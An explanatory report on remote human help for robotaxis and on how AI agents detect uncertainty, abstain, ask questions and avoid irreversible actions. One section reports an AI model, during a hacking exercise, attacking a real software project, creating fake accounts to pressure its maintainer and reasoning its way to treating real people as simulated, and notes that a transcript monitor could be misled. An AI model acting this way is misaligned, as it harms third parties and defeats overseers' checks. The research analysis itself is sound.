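Only Waymo gave a staffing figure. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants worked in the Philippines.

Markey's office considers the longer delay to the Philippines a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That is relevant to Tesla, because a car moving at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms. The evidence is much weaker for remote assistance, in which a human only advises the car. The office acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for it, and an extra 100 ms makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds.

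The office also objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where the cars drive and leaves complex emergencies to its American team. Waymo has not published error rates for the two groups, which would help settle the dispute.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often humans help their vehicles. Without that figure, outsiders can't estimate how heavily the cars rely on remote assistants or how close the assistants are to being overloaded. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about performance, because the software resolves most requests itself. Waymo also said its requests per mile have fallen, but did not give the rate.

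About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. The company credits better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres, and it can also use human-reviewed paths as training data. However, the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so the figures don't show that Motional's cars need less help overall.

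### San Francisco without power

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some got stuck at dark traffic lights waiting for remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go, because the cars' requests had piled up.

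Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its service. The check had worked in smaller outages.

The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble, according to the company. |
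| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise well above normal, and some cars wait at dark intersections for an answer. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
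| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the most reports about driverless cars. |

The reports probably peaked after the suspension because the cars still had to finish trips, park or return to a depot through the same dark intersections.

Three weeks after its representative had called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, Waymo reported that its fleet had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, therefore overstates the number of vehicles in describing more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the other 63 or so.

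Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, they would equal less than a quarter of the more than 7,000 dark signals the cars got through that day. Waymo has not published where the cars stopped or for how long, so the city can't work out how many stops blocked an important route.

The city's main complaint was that it couldn't reach Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. In an earlier incident on June 8, 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

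SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes. SFMTA says its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage. It also believes its staff were too busy to log every case.

A surge at 5 p.m. explains the evening's queues well, but it doesn't explain the car that firefighters met at the substation more than two and a half hours earlier. It also doesn't fully excuse the hotline's problems, because Waymo had been warned in June. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

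### What changed afterwards

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as having a blackout. Cars in a marked area no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity.

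The Voice of San Francisco reports that Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted a workforce that could grow quickly in an emergency. State rules now set deadlines meant to address the worst failures of that evening. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

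Neither deadline covers requests from the cars themselves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed that remote assistance also needs regulation.

Marking a blackout area is a good fix for blackouts, but in an earthquake the cars might send thousands of requests about cracked roads, rubble and people walking in the street, and no single message could answer them all. Smart Cities Dive reports that the legal scholar Matthew Wansley and his co-authors want regulators to make companies rehearse different emergencies in simulations. SFMTA also asked for joint exercises, with requirements that increase with fleet size.

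### How a backlog builds up

A queue for remote help can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can handle them. For example, if 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they clear 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send a request every three minutes, about 267 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by about 127 a minute. After five minutes, about 635 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about four and a half minutes.

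The backlog can't grow like this for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If each car drives for three minutes between an answer and its next request, the queue levels off with about 420 cars driving and 380 waiting. The 420 send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can handle. The average wait is about 2.7 minutes, long enough to count as one of the stops Waymo reported.

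This is an illustration rather than a reconstruction. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and the figure of 70 assistants is worldwide and dates from two months later. Waymo also hasn't published how long an assistant takes to confirm a dark signal.

In the example, doubling the staff would raise capacity to 280 requests a minute, and halving how often each car needs help would cut demand to 133 a minute. Either would stop the backlog from growing, but the second would be quicker because a company can send a message to its fleet much faster than it can find 70 trained people. Zoox also monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis. In the example, that would mean cutting the fleet from 800 cars to 420.

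### Why staffing for average demand fails

On an ordinary day, a company can predict well how many requests for help its cars will send. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one every 30 minutes on average, or 100 a minute in total, and 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 140 will arrive in a single minute only about once every ten days, and the assistants will clear the few left over almost at once.

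Then a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each starts sending a request every three minutes instead of every 30. This adds 240 requests a minute, for a total of 340. But one six-hour blackout a year raises the annual average only from 100 to about 100.2 requests a minute. A company that planned around the average would hardly notice the blackout in its figures, even though demand was more than double its capacity for those six hours.

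In a blackout, many cars send requests at once because they all run the same software and meet the same trigger at the same time. Sharing assistants between cities helps with ordinary peaks, but in a large surge it can spread the delay, since a car in Phoenix may wait behind hundreds of requests from San Francisco. Backup channels can fail at the same time. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its emergency hotline.

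No company can afford enough staff for every possible surge, so what a car does when nobody answers also matters. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. At a dark traffic signal, a robotaxi that already has the right rule could wait 30 seconds for a reply, then apply the rule if the intersection is clear. Proceeding without a reply would be reckless if the software had no reliable answer of its own, as with floodwater of unknown depth. The software would therefore need to distinguish requests for a second opinion from requests that must be answered before the car can proceed.

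### A wrong answer about a school bus

Fast answers can also be wrong, as in the Austin school-bus violation of January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was approaching a bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

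All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as evidence against them. It is a strong counterexample, but the companies' claim is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject an answer to a factual question, since it asked only because it was unsure.

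Still, the software should combine an assistant's answer with its own earlier estimate. Suppose it estimated a 90% chance of active signals, and assistants answer this question wrongly 1% of the time. The probability of a mistaken "No" is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability of a correct one is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. After a "No", the software should still estimate the chance of active signals at 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%.

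If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is active is below 0.1%. After one "No" the chance is still higher than that, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second assistant. Another "No" would lower the chance to about 0.09%, which is just low enough, but only if the two assistants' mistakes are independent. They might well make the same mistake, because both are looking at the same unclear video.

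Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw outdated video because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so a missing licence is unlikely. A normal delay doesn't explain the assistant's answer, because the bus had its signals on before the car sent the question and still had its stop arms out when the car passed. The assistant may have misread the video or pressed the wrong button.

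Work pressure is another possibility. Waymo judges its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, and someone who confirms hundreds of routine guesses may start answering out of habit. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced a bill with standards for assistants' location, delay and qualifications, and reporting requirements. A ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the error in Austin, and a limit on delay probably wouldn't have either. Reporting could do more good, especially if companies had to publish how many of their assistants' answers were wrong.

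### Help reaches only a car that asks

In Austin, the software detected that it needed to check. Many of the failures in the recalls would not trigger such a check, because the software detects no problem when it treats a coned-off lane as open or gives a utility pole a low damage score.

Remote advice can prevent an accident only if the software flags the problem, someone answers in time, the answer is right, and the car follows it. If the software flags half of all dangerous situations and each later step succeeds 99% of the time, advice prevents about 49% of the accidents. Perfect assistants would raise this only to about 50%. Flagging 60% of dangerous situations, with no change to the later steps, would raise it to about 58%.

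But a more sensitive detector would send more requests. The earlier fleet example had 960 million checks a week and runs of false alarms lasting ten seconds each. If each run led to one request, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten requests a minute, which 70 assistants could easily handle. At 3%, the rate implied by the best semantic monitor, there would be about 286 a minute, twice what they could clear. Too many false alarms would keep assistants from reaching the cars that need them, so detection and remote help have to improve together.

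### Would it help to watch the cars all the time?

Continuous monitoring would remove this dependence, because a human could notice a flooded road even if the software judged it safe. But the fleet in the earlier example is on the road for 267,000 hours a week. With one person watching each moving car, the company would need about 6,700 full-time staff, even if they took no breaks.

Those people would also have to watch for rare events, which humans do badly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for up to two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A person watching a robotaxi would have far less to report. If a novel hazard appears every 10,000 miles, a person watching one car would see one about every 17 working weeks.

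A safety driver was in the car during the 2018 Tempe crash, but the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and had become complacent about the automation. Companies with remote assistants try to limit similar lapses. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, which may be tolerable for handling occasional requests but would be too long for constant monitoring.

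A person who notices a problem still needs time to take control of the car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and drivers who had been reading tended to take longer. At 25 mph, a car travels 22 metres in 2 seconds and 290 metres in 26. For a remote watcher, the connection would add further delay.

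A remote human watching the car is more likely to be able to help when trouble develops slowly or the car has already stopped. Someone monitoring the car in Austin could have seen the school bus's stop arms for themselves, and someone monitoring the car in San Antonio might have had time to order it to stop for the flood.

A company could also choose which cars to watch without relying on the cars' own uncertainty estimates. Staff could follow cars near schools at pick-up time, on low-lying roads after heavy rain, or close to a lane that another car has just entered by mistake. This would need far fewer people than watching every car, but would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of.

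Random checks would catch some of the hazards for which the car never sent a request, though mostly too late to help that car. Reviewing 1% of all driving would take about 67 full-time staff for the same fleet. If a novel hazard appeared every 10,000 miles, the staff would see about four a week, or 200 a year. That would be enough to estimate the share of hazards the software misses to within about seven percentage points.

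## Do general-purpose AI agents notice unfamiliar situations?

An outsider can guess that Waymo's training data included few pickups towed backwards with their front wheels turned. Guessing what is missing from a general-purpose AI agent's training data is much harder, because developers train its language model on a large part of the internet.

Even a complete list of that data would be of little help in identifying unfamiliar situations. Almost no request longer than a few sentences appears in it word for word, yet models handle most requests without trouble, so the lack of a close match is a weak warning. An ordinary request can also come from an unusual situation. If a user asks an agent to delete some old backups, training will have included many similar requests, but the right action depends on whether another copy of the files exists, which the request doesn't mention. As with the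 puddle and the flood that look alike, a detector that examines only the input can't tell the two cases apart.

Researchers therefore test for narrower things that can stand in for novelty. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove inactive customers from its database. At least four things could trip it up:

- A fact is missing. The last order is dated 03/04/2025, and nothing indicates whether that means March or April.
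- The instruction is ambiguous. "Inactive" could mean six months without an order or five years.
- A tool behaves unexpectedly. The order search is broken and returns nothing for anyone, so every customer looks inactive.
- The environment is not what the agent assumes. The agent treats the database as a test copy, but it is the live one.

In each of these cases, the usual procedure gives a bad result, and the agent has to detect that before it acts. The case may still be familiar to the model, since vague requests and broken tools are common. The first two cases are the easiest to turn into tests and have the best measurements.

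### Questions that have no good answer

If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, the dose depends on the dog's weight. A model asked for the dose without being told the weight should ask for it or explain what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by taking a solvable problem and deleting everything before the final question.

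They gave the questions to 20 models and measured how often each abstained, which included expressing uncertainty or pointing out the gap. A smaller language model classified the responses, and it matched human labels 88% of the time when the researchers compared the two.

Models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing information. Model size hardly mattered, as Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

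Models trained to reason step by step did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less than the ordinary models they were built on, often because they invented the missing detail. Some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting the models reason longer made their answers to solvable problems more accurate but generally made them abstain even less.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. But the likely cause of those scores may still affect newer models. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one open model after each stage of its training and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Presumably every problem in that stage had a correct answer, so the model was never rewarded for pointing out that a problem had none.

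*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls this problem the detection-to-abstention gap. Similarly, the San Antonio car detected the floodwater but did not stop for it.

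### Does cautious wording mark the mistakes?

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models sounded only slightly less sure when they were wrong. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 for detecting errors, where 0.5 is guessing.

These rates imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. An agent that consulted a human whenever its draft contained a hedge would do so for 17% of its answers and still miss three-quarters of its mistakes.

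Some of the questions didn't specify their subject, such as "When did she win it?" with no earlier mention of a person or a prize. When models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they hedged those errors about as often as errors on complete questions. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) named an assumption or noted that something was missing. The 471 exclude responses that requested clarification instead of answering, so 5.7% is not the rate at which models requested clarification.

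Models do better when asked for a probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But an agent rarely gets a list of options to choose from. Kirichenko and colleagues also point to several papers in which stated confidence worked poorly or failed to carry over to new kinds of questions.

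### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60 and makes no mistakes. The model that guesses ranks higher because it averages a score of 64, with 36 mistakes.

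A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a mistake costs *k* points, a guess is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold for stopping a car also depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

Kalai and colleagues want researchers to change how existing tests are scored instead of adding new tests for false statements. They argue that the existing tests dominate the leaderboards, so a developer could do badly on a new honesty test and still be rewarded for guessing on the others. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

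The argument probably applies even more strongly to agents. Many coding tests run without a user and check only whether the finished program works. An agent that stops to ask a question in such a test gets no reply and no points, so it scores best by picking an interpretation and continuing.

Better scoring can teach a model to act on its doubts, but it helps much less when the model's estimate of *p* is wrong. A 2024 proof, described in *The System Hallucination Scale*, also shows that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input. Like the theorems about novelty detectors, the proof doesn't establish how often a model will fail on the inputs it actually gets.

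### Do coding agents ask before they build?

Several tests from 2026 add a simulated user who can answer questions. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a language model to make clear programming tasks ambiguous in one of three ways, such as by leaving out a necessary condition. The model also lists the details a good question would recover, for example, that the user wants results in descending order. The test instructs the agent to ask questions when a task is ambiguous or lacks important details. It therefore measures whether an agent can find a gap when told to look, which is easier than noticing one unprompted.

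*SWE-Clar* (2026) is closer to real work. The agent plays a freelancer who inspects a client's existing code and files, asks questions over several messages, and must decide it has enough information before it starts building. The agent is warned that the old code's behavior is "evidence, not proof" of what the client now wants.

A question also has to be worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing information affects success most and which questions users can answer, then trains a model on both. A client can probably say whether cancelled orders belong in a sales report, but may not know which database index would be faster. Asking about the index wastes the client's time, even if the agent has correctly identified something it doesn't know.

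In *SWE-Clar* and *Asking What Matters*, agents ask questions before they start work. The customer-database agent could ask then what "inactive" means, but it would discover the broken search only halfway through the job. *AgentAbstain* (2026) studies the wider problem of whether agents can tell when not to act.

### How often agents stop in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on real interruptions, including from 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each session consists of turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

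New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each step, so they had more reason to step in later. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

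Anthropic also sorted the reasons on both sides. These were the five most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
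| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but harder tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a random one in twenty decisions would also ask more questions on them. Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

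Users' reasons for interrupting give a rough idea of what the agent missed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, about 3% of their turns end with the user correcting the agent or supplying missing context. A user with 50 turns in a day would interrupt for this reason once or twice. The agent must miss more than this, because the estimate counts only the misses that a user spotted while the agent was still working.

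The data cover a single company from late 2025 to early 2026 and come mostly from programming, where a user can check the result by running it. Claude itself classified the reasons because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. Still, robotaxi companies refuse to publish this kind of record.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

Wrong assumptions about the environment are the hardest of the four problems to study, and the best evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

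According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

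The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet connection was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

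After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order greatly reduced attacks, while facts about the target had made no difference, but 12% is still a bad failure rate for a direct ban.

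Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have refrained partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

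The models' written reasoning offers some clues to the cause. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any mention of possible harm to real people or systems. When the models did mention it, they often then concluded that the people or the environment were simulated.

Many of the arguments for that conclusion were bad. In one common example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers often use such assistants. If the file is equally likely in a real project and a staged one, finding it should not change the estimate. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one favored a simulated maintainer. Careless mistakes would sometimes have favored a real one, so the researchers' suspicion of "motivated reasoning" seems justified.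 In a separate investigation of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

### How far the flood comparison goes

Both the car in San Antonio and Mythos 5 in the experiments had relevant information and went ahead anyway. A more sensitive detector might not have helped much in either case, because the information they already had did not change their actions as it should have.

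The similarity ends there, because Mythos 5's conduct was harmful and missed novelty explains only part of it. The car continued a legitimate trip badly, whereas the agent's plan depended on deceiving people and slipping malicious code into their work. Uncertainty about whether those people were real should have been enough for the agent to reject the plan. Similarly, a driver who can't tell whether a figure in the road is a person or a mannequin must stop without first working out which it is.

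The evidence of detection also differs. Waymo's software registered the water during the drive, whereas Mythos 5 gave its answers in separate runs, after a question had directed it to the maintainer. Those answers don't show that the model represented the danger in the same way while it was working, and in many of the attacks its reasoning never mentioned the danger. During a long task, an agent may fail to consider something it would identify at once if asked.

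The test was also extreme. Few office tasks involve a model with its hacking safeguards off and instructions to break into a network, so the attack rates can't be applied to ordinary use. But an agent with no hostile plan could make the same kind of error by mistaking a live database for a test copy.

### Training models to abstain

Training is the most direct remedy. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that rewarding efficient reasoning also helps, which fits the earlier result that longer reasoning made abstention worse. Anthropic already trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

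If one example is enough, training may mainly change how readily a model abstains, without improving its ability to tell useful questions from needless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests need a question. An agent that asks about 40% of those and 2% of the rest asks 40 useful questions and 18 needless ones. After training, it might ask about 80% and 20%, for 80 useful questions and 180 needless ones. A test that counted only the useful questions would record this as a doubling in performance.

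In *AbstentionBench*, at least, models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so they had room to abstain more often. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

### Reading the model's internal state

If a model internally represents that a fact is missing but doesn't mention it, a monitor could look for that representation. Engineers would run the model on many complete and incomplete requests, record its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. During real work, the classifier would score each new set of activations, and the agent would ask for help when the score passed a threshold. This adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

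Reasoning models have been found to register unsolvable problems internally, so a classifier that reads a model's internal state is a promising way to detect missing facts. It is less clear that it would detect a misjudged environment. The classifier learns from the gaps its developers included in training, and features chosen for one set of strange images did worse on others. A classifier trained on incomplete mathematics problems may have learned nothing useful about live databases. It also can't detect a danger that the model doesn't represent during the task.

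### A second model as a checker

Agents seem to need to be asked directly whether an action is within the task and whether it could hurt anyone. Before a risky action, a checker could give a second model the facts of the case and ask it these questions. In the AISI experiments, models consistently answered that the attack would cause harm once the summary contained enough evidence.

The original incident had less evidence, and Mythos 5 needed about four extra pieces before it was right more often than not, so a copy of the same model would probably have approved the attack. A different model might have done better, but all the models in the comparison produced some invalid arguments when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. Like the groups of image networks, the agent and its checker could miss the same problem.

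An agent's reasoning can also mislead the checker. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts would likely have missed Mythos 5's behavior in the company's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. It may be better to show the checker the planned action and the raw evidence before the agent's explanation. The drawback is that the explanation sometimes contains a good reason that the evidence alone doesn't reveal.

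### Setting a threshold for asking

Any of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can supply one with a guarantee. The car example used the method to limit false alarms, but for an agent it may be more useful to limit the cases where it should ask a question and doesn't. Suppose engineers collect 99 past tasks on which the agent should have asked, and score each one. The agent then asks about any new task that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of those scores. By the same ranking argument as for the car, the agent will fail to ask on at most 5% of new tasks that need a question, on average.

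The guarantee limits how often an agent fails to ask when it should, but not how often it asks needlessly, so a weak score leads to many needless questions. At the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, an agent that asked about every hedged answer and a random selection of the others would have to ask about 94% of its correct answers to catch 95% of its errors.

As with cars, the guarantee can fail when conditions change, which for an agent could mean a new client, an updated tool or a different kind of project. Each step in a task also depends on the steps before it, which adds a further complication. If the agent wrongly decides at the start that a database is a test copy, every later step may look routine and get a low novelty score.

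## How should a general-purpose AI agent stop and ask for help?

An agent that isn't sure whether a database is a test copy can usually stop with little downside. It works through a series of tool calls, and pausing between them doesn't create a hazard the way stopping a car in traffic can. Under the stopping rule for cars, it therefore makes sense for the agent to pause even if the chance of harm from continuing is tiny.

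The agent may still pause too late, after it has done something it can't undo. It may also pause halfway through an operation that is dangerous to leave unfinished.

### Which actions can an agent take back?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context (the text of the task and everything the agent has found out) from the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the outside world depends on what the agent did. Reading a file changes nothing, and renaming one can be undone exactly. An action is irreversible if making up for it is impossible or would take too much money or effort.

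Many actions fall in between, such as booking a flight that the agent can cancel for a fee. For these, designers have borrowed the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would include four irreversible ones on average.

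A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state. Rewinding only the conversation doesn't undo file changes or unsend messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which checkpoints of the whole system restored local files where rewinding the conversation had failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

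Restoring a local checkpoint does not undo an agent's actions on outside services. If an agent pays a bill and the system then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action happens exactly once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still.

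So it is safer to catch such actions before they happen. A system can queue outgoing actions until something has checked them. A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it, though this helps only if somebody reads the list. Limited permissions work without a reviewer, because an agent with read-only access can be completely wrong about a database without damaging it.

### A table nobody mentioned

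Suppose a company closes its online shop at 2 a.m. so that an agent can carry out a database migration, which changes how a database is organised while keeping its contents. The agent has six instructions:

1. Back up the database.
2. Create new customer tables.
3. Copy the customers into them.
4. Check that the numbers match.
5. Delete the old customer table.
6. Reopen the shop.

After the third step, the agent finds a table called "refund_holds". The instructions don't mention it, and its rows refer to the old customer table.

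Deleting the old table could also delete the refund records, depending on the database's settings. Or the table may be a leftover that nobody has used for years. If there is a 5% chance of losing records worth $100,000, the expected loss from continuing is $5,000.

If the agent rolls back, it removes the new tables and reopens the shop as it was. The company then has to repeat the work another night, which might cost $1,000. Rolling back is simple here because the shop is closed. If customers had been ordering during the work, restoring the backup would erase their orders. Rolling back also deletes tables, so the agent has to be right about which ones it created.

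If the agent stops and asks, the shop stays closed, which costs $500 an hour. Asking is the cheapest choice if an answer comes within two hours, but the agent doesn't know when one will come, and at 2 a.m. it may not come at all. A good policy is to wait two hours, when waiting has cost as much as a rollback, and then roll back if no one has answered. The company then never pays more than twice what it would have paid if the agent had known when the answer would arrive.

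The agent should stop between steps. If it notices the table while still copying customers, it should first finish or cancel the current batch. Databases support this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all.

The agent can also explain its doubt in a message. A useful one would be: "The table refund_holds has 212 rows that refer to the old customer table. I have deleted nothing. Does anything still use it? If I have no answer by 4 a.m., I will restore the old structure and reopen the shop." The reader then knows what is at risk and what the agent will do if no one replies.

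Better tools could find the table before the work starts, when stopping does no harm. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes such checks in a new version of Prisma, a widely used migration tool. The tool records the structure a database should have and won't start a migration if the actual structure is different. It also tests the database before and after each operation and labels destructive operations. Madden is promoting the product, but the main strength of these checks is that they don't depend on the agent's judgement.

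### Four agents that kept going

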